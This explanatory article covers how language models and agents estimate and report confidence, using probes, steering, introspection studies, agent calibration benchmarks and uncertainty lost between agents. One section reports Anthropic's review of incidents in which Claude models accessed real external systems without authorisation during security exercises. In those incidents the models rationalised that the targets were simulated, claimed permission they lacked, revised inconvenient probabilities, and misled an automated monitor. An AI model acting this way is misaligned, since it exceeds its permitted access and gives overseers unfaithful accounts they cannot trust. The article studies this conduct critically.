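A probe reads a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces at every token. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model only to answer a question, without mentioning confidence, and recorded the activations h at the end of the prompt, before the answer began. They also had the model answer the question 50 times and took the share of correct answers, a, as the target. The probe is a list of weights w that minimises

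Σᵢ (w · hᵢ − aᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term keeps the weights small so that the probe does not memorise its training questions. Miao and Ungar chose λ using a second set of questions and tested the probe on a third.

On the test questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy. Another probe, trained to predict the model's stated confidence, explained up to 85% of the variation in that confidence. The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). That alone is weak evidence that the two are separate, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. However, Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for accuracy and for stated confidence, and found them nearly as far apart as random sets.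 The activations therefore contained information about likely errors that was mostly missing from the stated confidence.

Miao and Ungar then used the first probe to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, they shifted the activations while the model was stating its confidence, by an amount chosen to bring it close to the probe's estimate. On mathematical problems, ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral-7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. They averaged each stated confidence over 50 generations, so a single report might improve less. They also found that the directions for confidence and accuracy pointed opposite ways when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. At least for small models, this is a reason to ask for the confidence in a separate step.

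A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, the activations may indicate that a question is of a difficult kind, and a probe can learn this even if nothing later in the model depends on it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could read both correctness and stated confidence at places in the text where altering the activations did not change the confidence the model went on to state.

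### Changing the signal to see what depends on it

A causal test alters the activations and checks whether the output changes. The most common method is steering. Researchers average the activations over high-confidence cases, subtract the average over low-confidence cases, and add a multiple of the difference while the model handles a new question:

v = mean(h, high confidence) − mean(h, low confidence)

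h′ = h + αv

If stated confidence rises when α is positive and falls when it is negative, the model's output depends on something along that direction.

Kumaran and colleagues used this to find out when a model forms its confidence. Their main model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, read a trivia question, its own answer, and then a request to rate its confidence. Steering changed the rating when applied at the line break directly after the answer, which the model processes before it reaches the request. Steering one token later had no effect. They also copied the activations at the line break from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. This lowered the second question's rating, although its wording and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had no comparable effect.

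So when someone asks for its confidence, the model retrieves an assessment it formed just after answering rather than inventing a figure. That assessment contains more than the token probabilities. The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the token probabilities explained only 10%. The line break played the same role in a smaller Qwen model and, in most tests, in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

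*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied whether this internal confidence affects what a model does. The study had four phases and used 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

| Phase | What the researchers did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gave no way to abstain and measured confidence | GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly |
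| 2 | Added an option to abstain | GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%, and its confidence in phase 1 was the best predictor of when |
| 3 | Steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence | Abstention ranged from 66.5% to 7.0%, against 28.2% without steering |
| 4 | Told the model to abstain below a stated threshold | GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but did not follow it exactly |

In the third phase, the causal test, about 67% of the steering effect came from confidence moving between the abstention option and the real answers, and about 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. One weakness is that the steering direction partly represents the choice itself, because the researchers built it from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The experiment shows that an internal signal controls abstention, but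 it is weaker evidence that the signal estimates the chance of being right. A probe at the same position separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

The fourth phase has a practical consequence for anyone who writes a threshold into a prompt. For GPT-4o, with confidence c and threshold T in per cent, the threshold at which the model abstained half the time was roughly

T = 1.8c − 97.6

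If GPT-4o were told to answer only when more than about 46% confident, it would still abstain on half of the questions where its measured confidence was 80%. Gemma 3 27B gave its own confidence much less weight, relative to the threshold, than GPT-4o did. A developer who needs a definite cut-off should collect the model's confidence figures and apply the cut-off in software.

### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

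A follow-up experiment suggests that stated confidence is only partly about correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. In a later step, each model decided whether to show its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". For each set of results, Kumaran compared how well the confidence figure predicted the two outcomes:

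gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

Over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, the gap for stated confidence averaged 0.16. For token probabilities it was close to zero.

A positive gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its estimate falls below some level, the estimate will predict that decision better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for and tested the remainder. If the remainder were only noise, it would predict neither outcome. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, it predicted the later decision with a median AUROC of 0.64 but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The argument depends on token probabilities capturing most of the evidence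 for an answer, which is doubtful for reasoning models, where stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

The activations of Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern. A probe applied just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction not shared with token probabilities also changed how often the model abstained. If the tester behaves similarly, its stated confidence of 0.7 partly reflects its readiness to stand by the answer. If a downstream agent then asked "Are you sure you want to report this?", a yes would add little information because it would draw on much the same signal.

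These results fit poorly with Miao and Ungar's conclusion that models have the knowledge but fail to express it. In Kumaran's experiment, the correctness probe did about as well as the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined, so there was little hidden knowledge to recover. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the discrepancy. Miao and Ungar predicted average accuracy over 50 attempts, while Kumaran predicted whether a single answer to a factual question was right, which depends more on chance.

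Some overconfidence seems to arise when the model turns its internal state into words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence figures to a small group of components, and altering those components substantially improved calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Llama-3-8B's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 52 percentage points before training and by 4.5 afterward, mainly because training changed how the later layers convert the internal state into a figure.

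### Experiments on introspection

A model that states its confidence is reporting on itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for counting such a report as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state changed. The state must influence the report internally, so a model that works out its state by rereading its own output does not qualify. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, so saying "love" just because something has activated the concept of love isn't enough.

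Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts into Anthropic's Claude models. To obtain a concept such as "all caps", Lindsey recorded the activations for a text in capitals and subtracted those for a control text. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one, while adding the concept to its activations. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts their false alarm rate at close to zero. The model often reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, so the detection was internal. Lindsey cautions that the model may have invented the rest of its description.

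Lindsey also tested a model's reports about its earlier steps. When Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model had apparently based its answer on its earlier internal state, and altering that state was enough to produce a false account of its intentions.

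Later work has replicated the detection result and disputed its meaning. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found the effect in open models, including one with 32 billion parameters. Their token probabilities showed signs of detection even though their sampled answers usually reported no injection. The paper also cites evidence that models can't reliably distinguish an injection from a matching change to the input text, which suggests they may only be detecting that something is unusual. Other researchers, cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, fine-tuned models to detect injections, with up to 95.5% detection, 71.2% correct naming and no false alarms on concepts absent from training. The low rate in ordinary models is therefore not a fixed limit, but training a model to detect artificial injections doesn't show that it would describe its ordinary states more accurately.

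Stated confidence meets Lindsey's grounding condition, since swapping activations changes it, but it does less well on accuracy. A model's stated 0.7 probability of being correct may reflect a real internal state and still describe it wrongly.

### Written reasoning and the grounds of an answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and readers may assume this reasoning explains the answer or action. The reasoning is faithful if it states what actually determined the result. Researchers test this by changing a possible cause and checking whether the result and the explanation change with it. *Latent Introspection* cites a 2023 experiment in which features of the prompt biased models towards particular answers and the models made up other explanations for choosing them.

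In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, the company had described three of the incidents and concluded that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this conclusion on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

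The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of the model, one at a time, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly identified only 1% as real, described 72% as part of a simulation, and left the question open for the rest. The comparison is not exact because the copies were answering a direct question, but that can't easily explain why the model called so much of the same evidence simulated. Anthropic concluded that the context of the run had biased the model's reading.

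Anthropic also edited the transcript and had the model continue from there. At one decision point, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of continuations that acknowledged it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share that went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting because it believed the system was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often. Only a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from taking its planned route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of continuations.

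In another incident, the written reasoning did affect the model's actions. An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. When Anthropic inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that the environment was real, the model stopped every time, and when the sentence said that the environment was simulated, it never stopped. Written reasoning can therefore influence a model's later actions even when it is a biased account of the evidence.

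### Answers to follow-up questions

Anthropic also paused the transcripts and questioned the models. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of samples that its actions might affect real systems. Later in the run, that share fell to between 5% and 25%, and for a long stretch to almost zero. It admitted possible harm in 27% of samples when told its answer was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

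Mythos 5's numerical confidence was also unsteady. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing in that case, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% without any new evidence. A probability that changes because it has become inconvenient is not a usable report of uncertainty. In 56% of the cases where Mythos 5 had admitted some possibility of harm, it responded to the same challenge by claiming certainty that the environment was simulated. In only 7% of them did it stop or limit its actions.

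Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different account, in which it recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission. In one sample, it had given a 95% probability that it was authorised just before conceding.

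The second question strongly hinted at the right answer, so the model's concessions don't prove that it had known this all along. Anthropic found that wording affected the answers generally. The edited transcripts are clearer evidence. Opus 4.7 acted against the real system in about 69% of reruns, and further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Its behaviour therefore depended on whether it seemed to have permission, but its reasoning raised that question in only 1.5% of reruns. Asking for the source of the authorisation revealed a gap that was not apparent from the 95% figure.

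### Translating activations into text

The remaining method looked for differences between what the models wrote and their internal states. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into a paragraph of text, and the T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the translation indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. Using the T-lens, Anthropic found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

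This is weak evidence that some statements were more confident than the model's internal state. The difference on the T-lens is small, and the translations can contain invented content. Anthropic also found signs of rationalisation in 4% of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. However, a translation such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the argument the model was openly writing. Anthropic considers these findings inconclusive on their own.

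Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most because its researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Both are reliable only if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly, which is the point in dispute. The edited transcripts seem to be better evidence on that point because they measure what the model does when one thing changes. But each rerun keeps the earlier actions in the transcript, and the model may just continue them. The written reasoning also misled one of the company's automated monitors, which accepted the claim that the environment was simulated.

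### Limits of internal readings

Probes and steering require access to a model's activations, which providers of commercial models rarely give. A probe may also become badly calibrated on a new task, as the one Damani and colleagues tested did. Miao and Ungar found that a steering direction taken from mathematical problems also worked on trivia and general knowledge, but that direction controls how confident the model sounds and doesn't predict whether the model is right. They tested only questions with checkable answers, which are very different from the work of an agent that runs for hours.

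The findings about internal confidence are uncertain. Kumaran's three studies, two of them with colleagues, all come from Google DeepMind, and their internal tests rely mainly on Gemma models. Results also differ between Gemma versions. In Gemma 3, the steering directions for stated confidence and token probabilities were so similar that Kumaran did not try to separate their effects, so that causal result comes from Gemma 4 alone.

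Internal readings also don't capture uncertainty that comes from outside the model. Lin and colleagues point out that introspection cannot estimate the uncertainty caused by noisy tools and changing environments.

Two of Anthropic's methods need only text, so a developer who rents a model can also use them. The developer could reduce the number of active dosage sentences in the tester's evidence from 34 out of 40 to 20, rerun the last step, and see whether the stated confidence falls. They could also show the evidence to a fresh copy of the model without the proposer's hypothesis. If the confidence stays at 0.7, or the fresh copy reads the evidence quite differently, the original figure probably reflects the course of the run more than the evidence.

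## How well agents predict the success of their own runs

An agent usually reports after many steps of work, so its confidence should cover the whole run. Suppose the tester needs 30 steps to load the language model, write sentences, record the unit's activity and try the switching-off experiment. At any step t, its confidence should match the probability that the run will succeed, given everything it has done and seen so far:

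cₜ = P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the history up to step t, and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails.

The probability that a run will succeed is harder to estimate than the probability that a single answer is right, because tools can fail and an early mistake can make a run fail even if every later step goes smoothly. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, point out that training examples are scarce, because each one requires a complete run and a check of its outcome. Scoring each step separately doesn't avoid the problem, since several actions may be reasonable at the same step, and multiplying the step confidences gives an unreliable estimate for the whole run.

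### Estimates before, during and after the task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can predict their own success. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to about four files on average. Automated tests determined whether each attempt succeeded. A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the probability of success. It could read the code but not run or change it.

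Kaddour and colleagues collected these estimates at several points. Before the task, the estimating agent saw only the problem and the existing code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it saw the run so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, the proposed change to the code. In another version of the review, they prompted it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model (share of tasks solved) | Estimate | Average estimate | AUROC | ECE |
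|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 |

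Every average estimate was far above the share of tasks solved. After reviewing its finished patches, Gemini 3 Pro gave them an average 77% chance of success, but only 22% had succeeded. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful runs were below 30%. Even each model's best Brier score, from 0.26 for Claude to 0.51 for Gemini, was worse than the 0.17 to 0.23 the models would have scored by always predicting their own success rates.

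Estimates that agents made before starting a task were slightly better at separating successes from failures than estimates from an ordinary review of the patch, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one example, an agent asked to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and gave 82%, but the patch failed. The pattern held for all three models, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

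Looking for bugs gave the best calibration for every model. In a task to add a field to a book catalogue's search results, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still drop the field and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. The bug-hunting review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

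For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the bug search lowered estimates by almost the same amount whether the patch worked or not, so it made the agent more pessimistic without helping it find failures. Platt scaling of the ordinary review reduced its ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But the corrected estimates would be little more informative than the average success rate, because their AUROC was only 0.58. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failed patches than for successful ones, which suggests they found real problems, but neither difference was statistically significant.

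Estimates made during the task predicted success no better. Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more in runs that eventually succeeded. Stopping runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped successful runs at least as readily as failing ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Claude's average returned to 61% when the reviewer saw only the finished patch, so the estimate depended heavily on what the agent was shown.

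Self-preference alone does not explain the agents' overconfidence. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about both sets of patches. Asking several models did not help much. Before the task, all three models agreed on whether the run would succeed for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

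### Calibration and discrimination in newer agents

Models have improved since then, but not evenly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026 for Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and code, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times and, after each run, reviewed the full history of the run and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

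Two OpenAI models released four months apart show the improvement on τ-bench. GPT-5.2 completed 60% of the tasks, with an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.57, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its successor, GPT-5.5, completed 80%, with an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.72, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

Some of the gain in calibration may come from better performance rather than better self-assessment. An agent that stated 90% after every run would have an ECE of 0.30 if it completed 60% of the tasks and 0.10 if it completed 80%, which is close to the observed values. The higher AUROC shows that GPT-5.5 also became better at recognising its failures. However, its Brier score of 0.16 was about what it would have got by stating its average success rate every time.

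The leaderboard in Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows how far apart calibration and discrimination can be:

| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 79% | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Best calibrated | 69% | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Least accurate | 13% | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The most accurate agent had the lowest AUROC of the 15, so its confidence was the least useful for choosing which answers to recheck, possibly because a strong agent fails mainly on tasks where the mistake is hard to notice. The least accurate agent was extremely overconfident, but its confidence scores were still fairly reliably higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and a correction fitted to past results could have made them usable.

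Faults in a benchmark can distort these scores. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, and leaving those tasks out improved measured calibration. On GAIA, agents could sometimes find the answers in a data file or on a website that hosted a copy, which would have made their confidence seem better founded than it was. Rabanser and colleagues closed these loopholes before producing their final results, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

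### Checking confidence along the run

A probability of success stated only at the end comes too late to stop a run that is going wrong, so Lin and colleagues measured calibration at checkpoints during the run. At every step t, their agents stated the probability cₜ that the whole run would succeed. Their trajectory-checkpoint ECE applies the ordinary ECE formula to the pairs (cₜ, Y) from all checkpoints, where Y is the run's final outcome.

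Pooling the checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose the tester states 50% at both checkpoints of every run. A hundred runs reach the first checkpoint, and 60 of them succeed. Half the runs then finish, and only 15 of the 50 that reach the second checkpoint succeed. Across all 150 checkpoints, the success rate is (60 + 15) / 150 = 50%, so the pooled ECE is 0. Yet the tester is underconfident by 10 points at the first checkpoint and overconfident by 20 at the second. Lin and colleagues make such errors visible with a signed gap for each step:

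g(t) = average confidence at step t − success rate of the runs that reach step t

They calculated it for four models. Two answered HotpotQA questions in at most six steps. The other two carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, in at most 50 steps.

| Model | Task | Pooled ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 0.13 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
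| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 0.21 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 0.65 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were much too confident late in the run. Runs that go well tend to finish early, so most of those still going near the limit are failing, and the models did not lower their estimates enough. Correcting the estimates with a single curve did not fix this. For Qwen2.5-32B, it reduced the pooled ECE from 0.13 to 0.03 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A developer who looked only at the pooled score would have thought the agent was well calibrated.

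Lin and colleagues also compared stated confidence with a baseline that predicted success from the step number alone. In ALFWorld, the baseline was better at both ranking and calibration. Its AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs, against 0.53 for the model's stated confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline reached 0.77 and stated confidence only 0.29, which is worse than guessing because the model tended to be more confident in runs that failed. The step number works well here because easy tasks end quickly. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task, with a 97% success rate, and 46 steps on the hardest, with a 14% success rate.

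The results differed on HotpotQA, where Qwen2.5-32B's stated confidence ranked runs about as well as the step number did. Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better than the step number but was less accurate as a probability. It ranked them better because nearly all of Gemini's runs were equally short, so the step number contained almost no information. Before building a monitor on stated confidence, a developer should check that it beats a step count on the same task. That baseline should not use the run's total length, which is unknown until the run ends.

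Lin and colleagues could also see when a run went wrong in ALFWorld, because the simulation can calculate how many steps remain to the goal. In runs that contained an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models were about 85% confident in the mistaken action. They recovered the lost progress in roughly 60% of these runs, but at most 10% succeeded, because undoing the damage had used up too many steps. A useful warning therefore has to come early, when these agents are highly confident in their own actions. It is unclear how far this applies to stronger agents, since the long runs all come from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and the only frontier model answered short questions.

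### Fitting a calibrator to the whole run

If the stated figure is a poor guide, a developer can estimate the chance of success from the record of the run. Zhang and colleagues do this with Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which works as follows:

1. Save the probability of every token that the agent generates, step by step.
2. Summarise these probabilities in 48 numbers, or features. They describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how it looks at the start and end, and how long the run and its steps are.
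3. Fit a logistic regression on past runs with known outcomes. It gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

c = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of features, w is the list of weights, and σ and the offset b work as in Platt scaling. A penalty keeps the weights small, as in Miao and Ungar's probes. The lasso version of this penalty sets most of the unhelpful weights to exactly zero, and it gave the best results in the comparison below. SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HLE is Humanity's Last Exam.

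| Source of the figure | SimpleQA: ECE / AUROC | GPQA: ECE / AUROC | HLE: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.12 / 0.66 | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.61 |
| Last step's token probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.07 / 0.70 | 0.14 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.63 |
| HTC with lasso | 0.07 / 0.75 | 0.10 / 0.71 | 0.03 / 0.64 |

Much of HTC's large improvement on HLE probably came from adjusting to the low success rate, since its AUROC there was only 0.64. Most answers on that exam were wrong, and HTC's offset lets it move confidence estimates below 0.5, which temperature scaling cannot do. The results on GPQA and SimpleQA are better evidence that the features help, because HTC's AUROC was about 0.1 higher than that of stated confidence on both.

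HTC needs little data. With 100 to 400 runs of SimpleQA, it was more accurate and more stable than neural networks trained on the raw probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on several datasets. On GAIA, which was not one of them, this version had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared. The main obstacle is that HTC requires token probabilities, which many providers withhold. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, are also older than today's frontier agents.

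### Training confidence on the final outcome

Another remedy is to train the agent itself. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extends the Brier reward that Damani and colleagues used for single answers. The agent states its confidence at every step, and training scores each confidence estimate against the outcome of the whole run.

The method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts the same task several times and learns from the attempts that do better than the group's average. Each round of training has four stages:

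1. The agent makes six attempts at each of four tasks, and states its confidence c at every step.
2. Each attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), and every step in it receives that label.
3. Each step earns a reward for the accuracy of its confidence.
4. The training reinforces a step according to how far its attempt's outcome and its own reward exceed the group's averages.

In the simplest version, the reward for a step is

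r = 1 − (c − Y)² + 0.4c(1 − c) + 0.2e

where e is 1 if the agent states its confidence in the required format. The term 0.4c(1 − c) keeps the agent from always stating 0 or 1, but it also makes the reward slightly dishonest. If the true probability of success is p, the best figure to state is (p + 0.2) / 1.4 instead of p. At p = 0.06, for example, the agent does best by stating about 0.19.

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld for 120 rounds with four variants of this reward. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the model continued to solve about 20% of tasks. The simplest variant ended at 0.12, roughly the error its extra term would cause. The two variants with the lowest ECE instead rewarded confidence that differed from the group's average.

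Much of the improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Failed runs contain far more steps than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to a run that succeeded. Always stating 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. The first three steps of each run are a better test, because long failed runs don't dominate them:

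| First three steps | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| ECE | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Success rate of the 10% most confident steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |

A control agent rewarded only for solving tasks and using the right format showed no clear improvement, so the gain came from scoring the confidence figures.

Hathidara then examined whether the agent had learned to recognise hard tasks or failing attempts. It had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it was likely to fail, and its confidence was more informative even at the first step, before any feedback. Among attempts at the same task, its confidence separated successes from failures no better than before training. If the tester were trained this way, the developer could use its confidence to decide which units to give it, but not to choose which of six attempts at the same unit to keep.

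On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training helped the agent tell good attempts from bad ones, but only in the first few steps. The AUROC of a 14-billion-parameter version rose by about 0.03 on ALFWorld. Hathidara trained each variant only once and did not test a frontier model, so the size of the gain for stronger agents is unknown.

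## How uncertainty is lost when one agent hands work to another

An agent can estimate its uncertainty well and still fail to pass it on to the next stage. Most agents pass on a search query, a tool call, a data field or a paragraph of text, which shows what the agent decided but usually not how close the decision was.

### Close calls and firm choices produce the same message

Suppose the proposer has studied two units, numbers 12 and 47, and gives these probabilities to three hypotheses about what each responds to:

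| Hypothesis | Unit 12 | Unit 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Any number followed by a unit of measurement | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Recipe quantities | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The pipeline's data format has one field for the hypothesis, so the proposer enters only its most probable hypothesis, which is "drug dosages" for both units. The tester then writes the same kind of sentences for both, although unit 47 needs a test that separates dosages from recipes and other measurements.

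The probabilities come from *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, where Shi, Zhang and colleagues use them for an agent choosing between three search queries. They describe the hand-off as a function Φ that turns a distribution π over the options into a single message:

message = Φ(π) = the option with the highest probability under π

Many distributions lead to the same message. A tester that estimates the risk from the message alone must give units 12 and 47 the same figure, because g(Φ(π₁₂)) = g(Φ(π₄₇)) for any function g it uses. Before the hand-off, the entropy of the proposer's distribution is 0.23 for unit 12 and 1.10 for unit 47, almost the maximum for three options. The message names one option in each case, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.

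Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, derive what such a loss costs. Write p for the probability that the answer is correct given everything the sender knows, and m for the best estimate a receiver can make from the message. Under the Brier score, the cost of the lost information is

extra loss = E[(p − m)²]

Suppose the two kinds of case are equally common and the proposer's probabilities are calibrated. A tester that sees only "drug dosages" can do no better than report the average, m = 0.655. Both values of p differ from m by 0.295, so the extra loss is 0.295², or about 0.09, which raises the Brier score from 0.14 to 0.23. Sending p with the hypothesis would remove this extra loss.

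Shi and colleagues call it confidence laundering when the receiving agent trusts a doubtful decision too much because it arrives in a tidy form. A complete tool call looks ready to run, and a filled-in data field looks validated. In one of their examples, an agent must find the birthplace of the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight*. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If the agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, the next agent sees no sign that the question was ambiguous.

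### Measuring uncertainty at both ends of a hand-off

*Lost in Communication* (2026) tested whether a receiving agent's own uncertainty reflects the sender's. A subagent replied to a task, and an orchestrator relayed the reply. The researchers applied four standard uncertainty measures to both agents, using three open-weight models and tasks involving factual knowledge, estimates of magnitude and tool use. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content stayed the same. The paper calls this weakening of the signal "vanishing uncertainty".

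The earlier example helps explain this result. The proposer's ten answers had a semantic entropy of 0.90, but if an orchestrator receives only "drug dosages" and relays it ten times, all ten messages will mean the same thing and the entropy will be 0. The orchestrator has good reason to be certain about what the proposer reported, but not about whether the report is true. A developer who measures confidence only at the last agent will therefore miss doubts that arose earlier.

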